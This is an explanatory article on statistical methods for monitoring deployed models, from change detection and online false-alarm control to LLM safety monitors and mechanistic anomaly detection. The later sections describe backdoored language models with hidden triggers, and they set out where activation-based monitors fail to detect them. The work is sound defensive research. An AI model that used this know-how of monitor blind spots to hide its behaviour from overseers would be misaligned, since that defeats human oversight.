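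The drawback is a longer delay, especially for late changes, because the gambler usually loses money while readings are normal. Bets that are fair on average still reduce the typical capital, since a 40% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves 84% of the original amount. With the 1.5 − p bet, the typical capital after 1,000 normal readings is about 10^−20. If every p-value then dropped to 0, the capital would reach 100 after 123 readings, compared with 12 for a gambler who had just started.

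A CUSUM version of the method solves this by comparing the capital with its lowest previous value rather than with 1. It guarantees instead that the average run length is at least c. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalise the idea to many problems in which nobody knows the exact distributions before and after the change. One of their detectors starts a new gambler with a capital of 1 at every reading and adds up all the capitals. If nothing has changed, the total grows by at most 1 per reading on average, so it takes at least c readings on average to reach c.

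Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so keeping the chance of ever raising one below 100% requires an infinite average run length. A finite average run length suits users who can tolerate an occasional false alarm, and an infinite one suits those for whom even a single false alarm would be a serious problem.

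They also show how much delay the second guarantee requires. In one of their examples, a single conformal test martingale almost always takes at least about 9% as long to detect a late change as it had already been running. A change after a million readings would go unnoticed for some 90,000 more. Their remedy is again to start a new gambler at every reading, but with starting capitals that add up to no more than 1, so that Ville's inequality applies to the total. The gambler who starts at the change has lost nothing, but has a very small stake. Making up for this takes roughly

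log T / D

readings, where T is the number of readings before the change and D is the average growth in the logarithm of the capital under the best possible bet. For a bell curve that shifts by one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so a change after a million readings takes about 28 readings to detect, ignoring smaller terms. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method with the same guarantee can have a smaller leading term for late changes. In their simulations, the new method was up to about 350 times faster than the single martingale.

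With conformal p-values, these guarantees again require exchangeable cases. Hourly temperatures are not exchangeable. A warm afternoon produces a run of similar p-values, so the gambler can win even when the climate has not changed.

### Streams of separate alarms

CUSUM and test martingales check whether one lasting change has occurred. A monitor that looks for individual anomalies, such as fraudulent payments, must judge each case separately. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm would make it miss nearly every anomaly in a long stream. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, but it needs all the p-values in a batch before it can flag anything.

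Online methods treat false alarms as a budget. A rule called LORD gives each case a threshold α_t, based only on earlier decisions, and flags the case if its p-value is no higher. It chooses the thresholds so that

(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of flags so far, or 1 if there are none)

never exceeds the target α. As in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the numerator is an upper estimate of the number of false alarms. Each flag increases the denominator and so allows higher thresholds afterwards.

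When anomalies are rare, the budget runs out, which statisticians call alpha-death. If the target is 10% and the monitor has flagged nothing in a million cases, its thresholds for those cases add up to at most 0.1, an average of at most one in ten million. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) find that newer rules designed to improve on LORD do equally badly when anomalies are rare.

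One solution is to gradually reduce the weight of earlier thresholds and flags, multiplying it by a factor δ slightly below 1 at each step. The method also adds a small constant η to the number of flags. A monitor that has flagged nothing can then keep a constant threshold of αη(1 − δ) forever. With α at 10%, η at 1 and δ at 0.99, this threshold is 0.001. A version of the method also handles p-values that depend on their recent neighbours, which are common in time series.

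Forgetting keeps the monitor able to detect rare anomalies, but the guarantee now covers only a smoothed, recent version of the false discovery rate. Long stretches without flags keep that rate low, even if most flags are false. For example, in a stream with no anomalies, a constant threshold of 0.001 would still produce about one false alarm per 1,000 cases. Every flag would be false, even though the smoothed rate met its target.

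### The latest score or the whole history

Language models produce answers step by step, and a second model called a verifier can score the answer after each step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether a monitor needs the history of these scores. Their simple monitor, CRC (for conformal risk control), stops the answer the first time its safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, they take n complete calibration answers known to be safe and count how many would be stopped at any step. They choose the highest threshold for which

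(number stopped + 1) / (n + 1)

is no more than the chosen limit. Because this counts whole answers instead of steps, the repeated looks are already included in the false-alarm rate.

They compared it with e-valuator, a method from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). E-valuator learns how much more likely a whole sequence of scores is in bad answers than in good ones, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. If the true distributions were known, the ratio would be a test martingale, and Ville's inequality would give a threshold that limits false alarms. That guarantee can fail when the distributions are estimated, and this version exceeded its false-alarm limit in two settings of the comparison. A second version sets its threshold from the highest ratio reached in each of a set of good answers.

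The paper presents most results as graphs, but a summary by the newsletter *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%. The delay is the average share of the answer or conversation completed before the alarm, counting only detected cases.

| Test | Detected, CRC | Detected, e-valuator | Delay, CRC | Delay, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths solutions, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
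| Wrong maths solutions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The simple threshold nearly matches e-valuator, the more complicated method, in three of the four tests. In the fourth, it misses many more harmful conversations. Its alarms in that test come earlier on average, but this does not necessarily mean it detects harm sooner. Each method's average covers only the conversations it caught, and the extra ones that e-valuator caught may have become suspicious only near the end.

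Sadhuka and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for using the score history. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, e-valuator detected 78% of failures at a false-alarm limit of 40%, while a calibrated threshold on the latest score detected 36%. But their actual false-alarm rates were 31% and 12%, so the threshold stayed much further below the limit, possibly because the verifier gave its probabilities as text. If it used only a few round numbers, many scores would be tied, and no threshold could bring the false-alarm rate close to the limit without exceeding it.

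The simple threshold probably performs well because the latest score already reflects the history. The verifier reads everything written so far before it scores a step, so adding up its scores partly counts the same evidence again. If the verifier misreads an early sentence, that error may also lower every later score, and ten low scores may then be little better evidence of a problem than one.

Accumulation should help more when each score covers only the newest step and the evidence is spread thinly over many steps than when a single step reveals the problem. Evidence is spread thinly in a watermark, for example, or when an agent leaks a little data in each of many actions. Accumulation may also compensate for a weak verifier. In the Red Teaming test, Schirmer and colleagues used a general safety classifier, whereas the FineHarm verifier had been trained specifically for its task.

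A better score can help more than a better rule for combining scores. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with the language model's own confidence in its words, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%, and all the monitors became much weaker.

The simple threshold also depends on answers ending, because calibrating it means checking whether each complete safe answer would have triggered an alarm at any point. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent safe tasks to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and a thousand scored steps from 20 tasks count as only 20. A stream that never ends has no complete cases to calibrate on, so its users need a method with a run-length guarantee or a test that is valid at any time.

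## Which real changes deserve an alarm?

A monitor that combines evidence over time can eventually detect almost any lasting change, however small. Suppose it compares a million old cases with a million new ones, and the average of one input has moved by 0.01 standard deviations. The gap between two averages of n cases each has a standard deviation of √(2/n), so the Z-value is

0.01 / √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 7.1.

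Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a hundred billion comparisons. The change is real, but it may not matter. For example, if the input follows a bell curve and a bank reviews every customer whose value is more than one standard deviation above the old average, the share it reviews rises from 15.9% to 16.1%.

With 10,000 cases on each side, the same shift gives a Z-value of only 0.7, so a monitor with more data raises alarms about smaller changes. Setting a minimum size for the shift only partly solves this, because a model's output may depend heavily on an input that has changed a little and not at all on one that has changed a lot.

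### Changes in inputs and changes in answers

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct answers, while concept shift changes that relation. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) illustrates both with a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model should do at least as well as before, because its training data include many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, the predictions may be poor. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the mix of ages may stay the same while the correct answers change.

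Two covariate shifts of the same size can have opposite effects on a model's error rate. Suppose the sepsis model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and 30% of patients are older. Its overall error rate is 9.5%. A 20-point fall in the older share, to 10%, lowers the error rate to 6.5%, while a 20-point rise, to 50%, raises it to 12.5%.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the general formula. As long as every kind of new case also occurred before, the change in error is the average over the old cases of

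(r − 1) · m,

where m is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and r is how many times more common that kind of case has become. Every case with m = 0 drops out, so the error changes only if the cases that the model gets wrong become more or less common.

Most detectors respond to the size of a shift, even when the model's accuracy improves. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model that predicts income level was 82% accurate on the old data and 91% on the new data, but 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm practically every time.

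### Testing for harm directly

If someone supplies the correct answers, a monitor can test the model's error directly. A shift is harmful if it raises the error above its normal level by more than a stated tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a test for harmful shifts, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it.

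The test allows for chance on both sides of the comparison. For the normal error, it takes the error on n calibration cases and adds a margin, for example

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

which gives an upper limit U that is too low with probability at most δ. For the error since deployment, it computes a lower limit L that is valid at any time. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' chances of being wrong.

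Suppose the model gets 10% of 1,000 calibration cases wrong, δ is 2.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The margin is 4.3 points, so the alarm goes off only if the lower limit exceeds 19.3%. A model whose error had nearly doubled to 19% would probably never trigger it. With 10,000 calibration cases, the threshold falls to 16.4%.

The test is also slow to detect late changes, because it tracks the average error since deployment. If the error is 10% for 900 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 300 days to pass 15%, even with perfect measurements. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a version that detects change points, which controls the average run length instead.

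An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If children make up 2% of patients and the new microbe raises the model's error for them from 10% to 60%, the overall error rises by only one percentage point. To catch this, a hospital needs a separate test for children or a loss measure that gives their cases more weight.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the expected loss on any decision exceeds a fixed level a, instead of averaging since deployment. They use a gambler, as in the test martingales described earlier, who multiplies the capital after each decision by

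1 + λ(loss − a),

where λ sets the size of the bet. An alarm at a capital of 100 again limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The method makes no assumption about how the data shift, but the loss must lie between 0 and 1 and the correct answer must arrive after each decision.

For example, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with a = 10% and λ = 2. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 2.8 and each right one by 0.8. If the error rises to 30%, a gambler who starts then typically reaches 100 after about 30 cases. If it rises only to 15%, betting with λ = 2 usually loses money. The best bet for that error is λ = 0.56, which takes about 380 cases to reach 100. Detecting small violations therefore takes many more labels, and the gambler has to learn from past cases how much to bet.

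Timans and colleagues run a separate betting test for each possible setting of a decision threshold, such as the threshold of an outlier detector, and rule out a setting once the bets against it have won enough. If no settings remain, the model itself needs an update. The limit on false alarms applies to each setting separately, so it does not cover a user who keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

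### Adapting to mild shifts

Conformal test martingales treat any departure from exchangeability as evidence, so a harmless change in patients' ages can set off an alarm. WATCH, a method from Prinster and colleagues, first tries to adapt to the new mix of inputs and raises an alarm only if this fails.

It does this with the remedy for drift mentioned earlier, giving each calibration case a weight proportional to

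w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among old inputs.

WATCH computes p-values from a score for each example, typically the size of the model's error. It weights the calibration examples to match the new inputs, so if young adults have become twice as common, each young adult in the calibration set counts twice. To estimate the weights, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones.

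Two gamblers run side by side. One bets only on the inputs, and a large enough capital starts the reweighting. The other bets on the p-values of the model's errors. Together they suggest a diagnosis:

| Gambler on inputs | Gambler on errors | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No important change |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, handled by reweighting |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
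| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis in the third row is the least certain, because a concept shift that coincides with a covariate shift would produce the same two alarms. The limit on false alarms also assumes exact weights, but the classifier can only estimate them.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on medical spending data, with a covariate shift after the first 500 of 3,000 new cases. For each prediction, the model gave a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the shift, the unadjusted ranges contained it more often than before, so the shift was harmless or even helpful. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH raised none, and it narrowed the ranges while still keeping the true value inside them 90% of the time. In a second test, on brightened photographs, WATCH raised no alarm over a slight change that set off the ordinary martingale,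 but it did raise one when 70% of the images were severely altered.

With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect concept shifts on three datasets, while the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. The advantage mostly disappears if users instead set a minimum average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm. With a minimum of 20,000 cases, WATCH's delays on the three datasets were 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the other test.

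WATCH has no tolerance for small concept shifts, so with enough data it could raise an alarm about one that barely affects the error. Its gambler bets on both unusually small and unusually large errors, so a concept shift that made the model more accurate could also trigger an alarm. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas is slower, but it checks the model's error, which is what users care about.

### Monitoring with few labels

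All these methods need correct answers, which often arrive late. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and may learn of a loan default months after the lending decision (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*).

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by having a second model, such as a large language model, label the remaining cases. Those labels may be wrong, so the method uses a small set of true labels to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate of the error is

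(error on unlabelled cases, using model-made labels) + (true error on labelled cases − their error using model-made labels).

Suppose a monitored model has an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled cases, measured against model-made labels. People label another 200 cases and find that the model got 24 wrong, or 12%. Measured against model-made labels, it got only 18 of the same 200 wrong, or 9%. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 8% gives an estimated error rate of 11%.

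The estimate is right on average, however bad the model-made labels are, because the second part cancels their bias. More accurate model-made labels make it more precise. If the two sets of labels disagree in ten of the 200 cases about whether the monitored model was wrong, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for the 200 true labels alone. People would have to label about 420 cases to get the same precision without the second model.

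Bad model-made labels can make the estimate less precise than one based on the true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both terms that use the model-made labels by a factor η, which the monitor can lower towards 0 if those labels prove unhelpful. The monitor must set η using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of upper and lower limits as Podkopaev and Ramdas, so the limit on false alarms requires no assumption about the second model.

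The second model can even be the monitored model itself, but this is useless if the loss only counts wrong answers. The labels would always match the model's own top answers, so the loss would show no errors.

The true labels must also come from a random sample of current cases, which is hard to get. A bank observes repayment only on the loans it approves, and fraud investigators mostly label payments that already looked suspicious. A correction based on such cases could be wrong for all the others.

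### Monitoring without labels

A monitor with no new labels cannot detect every harmful change. Suppose the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answers change. The distribution of the model's activations and outputs also stays the same, as does that of every statistic the monitor computes from them. The monitor will therefore raise alarms just as often as it did on normal data.

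Nguyen and colleagues showed this by swapping the class labels in ten datasets without changing the inputs. The models' accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, their detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. On the tenth, their sampling method had also slightly changed the inputs, and the detector responded to that change.

Old labels can help estimate the model's error on new data if the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. Importance weighting does this by computing the error on the old labelled cases, weighted by w(x). In the sepsis example, it would correctly predict, without new labels, that the error rises to 12.5% when half the patients are older. Nguyen and colleagues' statement that no label-free statistic can detect a shift towards cases the model gets wrong is therefore too strong. But the method fails if the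 new inputs include kinds of case that the old data lack, and only new labels can show whether the relation has changed.

CALD, a detector by Nguyen and colleagues, is designed for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. These networks can take a new labelled table as input and predict the labels of further rows without retraining. CALD briefly retrains the last part of such a network to predict the correct labels for some old rows while changing its earlier predictions for the new rows. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones, which keeps the loss on the old rows high, but the network can achieve both when the new rows are very different. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss on the old rows is unusually low.

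This still measures difference rather than harm, so Nguyen and colleagues added a second signal, a drop in the model's average confidence. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both signals do. The table gives averages over seven harmless shifts and eight harmful ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Correct silence on harmless shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 0.50 | 0.80 |
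| Drop in confidence alone | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Requiring a drop in confidence as well as a signal from CALD prevents many of CALD's false alarms and misses few additional harmful shifts. But confidence alone does better than CALD alone on both measures. Compared with confidence alone, requiring both signals raises the rate of correctly staying silent by 7 points but lowers the detection rate by 20. On PACS, a set of pictures in different styles, the shift cut accuracy by 28 points. Confidence alone detected it every time, while CALD and the combination each detected it 37% of the time.

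CALD caught the PACS shift every time when Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate separately for each dataset. However, they chose it using known examples of shifted data, which the users of a deployed monitor may not have. Relying on confidence can also fail, because an overconfident model, like the network that mistook dogs for trucks, would suppress real alarms.

The results also depend on what counts as harmless. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit at a 4.8-point fall in accuracy, based on a statistical bound for their sample size rather than a tolerance for errors. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.8%, so errors nearly doubled. Because that fall is within the limit, the study counts raising no alarm as correct, and the second signal increased the share of batches without an alarm from 0.42 to 0.97. A user who tolerates a fall of only two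 points would miss nearly every harmful batch from that dataset.

### Faults that look like population change

Sometimes the recorded data change even though the world has not. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to match some customers to their listening records and fills in zeros, even though they listen as much as ever. The model's input is similar in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for fixing the software.

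The two causes also require different methods of estimating the harm. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. If the cause is instead the matching fault, it treats active customers with missing records as truly inactive and overestimates how many will cancel. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed, so the old answers still apply. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured each method's error in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

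| What really happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when that assumption was wrong. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method.

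Leest and colleagues propose recording what happens inside the data pipeline, for example whether each customer's records were matched. Engineers can then reproduce a recorded fault on old labelled data, reweight those data to match the current population, and measure the model's performance. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help. The test is useful because a fault's size is a poor guide to its effect. A whole group of missing columns may do little damage, while a short delay in updating one important column may do a lot. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the effect of the fault from that of the population change generally improved the estimates, but the method can reproduce only faults that the pipeline records.

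### Baselines, tolerances and labels in practice

A test for harmful shifts requires a baseline error, a tolerance and correct answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often lack all three. The report, published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. Workshop participants questioned whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They also lacked high-quality correct answers, which are often late, costly or unavailable, according to one of the papers. The report collects experts' views and does not measure how common these problems are. It focuses on generative AI, where a baseline can be especially hard to define because many questions have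 no single correct answer.

The tolerance has to come from the harm errors do and the cost of fixing them, not from statistics. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and loses $500 on each wrong one. Every extra percentage point of error costs $500,000 a year. If retraining the model costs $1 million and would remove the extra errors for a year, retraining pays for itself once the error rate has risen by two points. A hospital would need a much lower tolerance if the errors were missed cases of sepsis.

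One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The right plan depends on the cause. After a concept shift, the model probably needs retraining on newly labelled cases. After a harmless covariate shift, updating the monitor may be enough. After a pipeline fault, engineers should repair the pipeline first, because retraining on the faulty data could teach the model that active customers with missing records are inactive.

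## Can a model's internal workings reveal anomalies that its outputs hide?

Different processes inside a model can produce the same output, just as different causes can produce a zero in the streaming service's listening records. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a model produced an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way.

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of making AI systems safe. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. If a robber is about to swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture,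 and a monitor that checks only the prediction would have nothing to flag. If the monitor could also identify the normal reason for predicting a diamond, it could check whether that reason applies to a new case.

This differs from flagging unusual inputs because a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or a very unusual one normally. In principle, the monitor could therefore ignore harmless novelty, such as a newly painted vault, as long as the model still predicts a diamond for the usual reason, which is that the diamond will stay put.

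### Explained and unexplained deviations

In the formal version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output on a case x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted set, which contains cases where people know that the model behaves normally, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new case x*, the monitor has to split the deviation in two:

f(x*) − E[f] = part explained by normal variation + unexplained part.

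The explained part of a deviation in f comes from the mechanisms that make f vary across the trusted set. A large unexplained part suggests an anomaly. Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b, and in the trusted set a varies while b is always 0. If f is 3 units above average because a is 3 units above average, normal variation explains the whole deviation. If a is average and b is 3, f is just as high, but normal variation explains none of the deviation.

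In another of Christiano's examples, a program turns 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a detector fires when there is a square near the centre. Usually it fires because the program drew a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so the monitor has to use the activations of the drawing program and the detector together. The lines form a square by chance, which would ordinarily make this noise, but it counts as an anomaly here because the user wants to know whether the program drew a square.

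ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, but described how a monitor could use one in a simple case. Suppose a behaviour has several separate reasons, each responsible for a known share of the trusted cases. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the builders are confident that bad ones account for at most a share ε of those cases. The monitor flags a new case if it can drop the reason behind that case and still explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. If real squares explain 99.9% of trusted detections, stray lines 0.1%, and ε is 0.2%, the monitor flags the stray lines and accepts the squares.

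This rule can also flag normal cases. If a thousand equally common reasons each explain 0.1% of the trusted cases and ε is 0.1%, the monitor can drop any one reason, so it flags every case. ARC considered these false alarms manageable, for example by making ε small enough.

### Distance between activations

Nobody can yet compute such explanations for a large network, so experimenters use statistical substitutes. The simplest is to record the activations at one layer for every trusted case and measure how far a new case's activations are from them. The formula for the Mahalanobis distance D, the many-dimensional version of the Z-value, is

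D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the list of activations for the new case and μ is the average list over the trusted set. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 2, the distance D is only 2.1, because they usually rise together. If one is at 2 and the other at −2, D is 8.9, although each is still only 2 away from its average. D can therefore detect unusual combinations of ordinary activations. A large D shows that the activations are unusual, but not that the output had an unusual cause.

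### Alice and Bob

In 2023, EleutherAI published models trained to answer questions in two ways. The models learned to answer as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule, which was still sometimes right, when it named Bob. The trusted set contained only Alice cases, and a detector had to tell new Alice cases from Bob cases. A simple method had an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could succeed just by checking for the name Alice.

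In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set had four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set had the other twelve Alice-like names, twelve Bob-like names and the hardest quarter of the questions. Normal test cases therefore differed from the trusted set in two benign ways, with new names and harder questions.

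With the Mahalanobis distance on the model Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). An unfamiliar name had been a reliable sign of Bob, but now the normal test cases had unfamiliar names too.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The local outlier factor compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. They applied it to the activations and to "attribution effects", which are estimates of how much the choice between "yes" and "no" would change if parts of the network took their average values. Another detector used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, and counted features that never appeared in the trusted set. Another, called quantum entropy, also used the unlabelled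 test cases, to find directions in which those cases varied more than the trusted ones.

| Detector | Average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution effects | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| New sparse features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Change in answer after rephrasing the question | 0.506 | not tested |
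| Quantum entropy on activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Most of these averages are well above chance but too low for a monitor that looks for rare anomalies. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 finds about 19% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one case in 1,000 is anomalous, only about 2% of the cases it flags would be anomalies.

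The detectors worked even when Bob gave the same answer as Alice, so the activations in these models revealed a difference that the outputs hid. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree.

The results varied greatly between tasks. The next table gives the average over detectors and the best result from any of them.

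| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
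| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The best results overstate what a user could expect, because choosing the best detector and layer requires labelled anomalies. Detectors scored low on Llama partly because it had not properly learned to treat Bob differently on hemispheres, sentence pairs and science questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, and most detectors failed there too.

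Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended strongly on how far apart the two groups of activations were. They measured this separation as the squared distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A different mechanism can therefore go unnoticed if it shifts the activations only slightly compared with their usual variation.

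The science questions were an exception, with poor detection despite good separation. The correct answers were nearly all "true" in the trusted set and nearly all "false" in the test, so this harmless change may have hidden the anomaly. The population questions had an equally extreme change, yet Mistral's detectors did well on them. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for these questions, switching from Alice to Bob and switching from easy to hard questions moved the activations in mostly different directions. A distance measure adds both kinds of change together, so it works best when the anomaly causes the larger shift.

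Combining detectors did not solve the problem. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the sparse-feature count had a correlation of 0.99 across datasets and layers, which suggests that they detect the same differences. Attribution effects gave more independent results, but simply adding them to the activations did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the researchers' methods would not reliably detect, and they gave the work a lower priority.

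### Perturbing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, leave the activations aside and ask how well the trusted cases can explain a new output. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own output for each trusted case and each new case.
2. Change the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) slightly and at random, many times, while staying close to the trained values and keeping the model accurate on separate normal cases.
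3. After each change, compute every case's loss, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give its original output.
4. Correlate the new case's losses with those of each trusted case, and flag it if the correlations are weak.

For example, many pictures of aeroplanes may depend on the same weights for recognising wings. A change that damages those weights raises the losses of all these pictures together. If a picture gets the label "aeroplane" only because someone trained the model to give that label to a checkerboard pattern, its loss depends on other weights. Invented losses for five changes show the difference:

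| Change | Trusted case | New normal case | New anomalous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The normal case's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted case's, and the anomalous case's losses have a correlation of 0. In practice, five changes would be far too few, because unrelated losses could easily correlate by chance. Keenan and colleagues found the method unstable with fewer than 100 changes and stable from about 250.

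They argue that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that hardly matter for normal cases, because otherwise it would harm normal performance and someone would probably notice. To check this in a small network that recognises digits, they ranked directions of weight change by their effect on normal performance. For clean images, the top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes. For images with a planted trigger, it took the top 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The mathematical version of the argument uses an approximation that they acknowledge is not strictly valid for real networks.

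Most of their tests used backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They rated defences for image models on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means blocking every attack without losing accuracy. With triggers in 5% of the training images, their best version for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, while the best competing method averaged 0.83. The figures fell to 0.63 and 0.59 when only 0.1% of the images had triggers. For each method that scores individual images, they used the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user could not find without labelled attacks.

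The table gives AUROCs for backdoored language models. In the first three rows, a fixed tag in the prompt triggers a hostile sentence. In the last row, the trigger is a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best rival | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 samples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
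| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 samples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The biography result is the most impressive because no single tag reveals the trigger. But in all four rows the anomalous output is the same hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could catch. The score may partly reflect how that short reply differs from normal ones. The tests also used only 313 normal prompts, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%.

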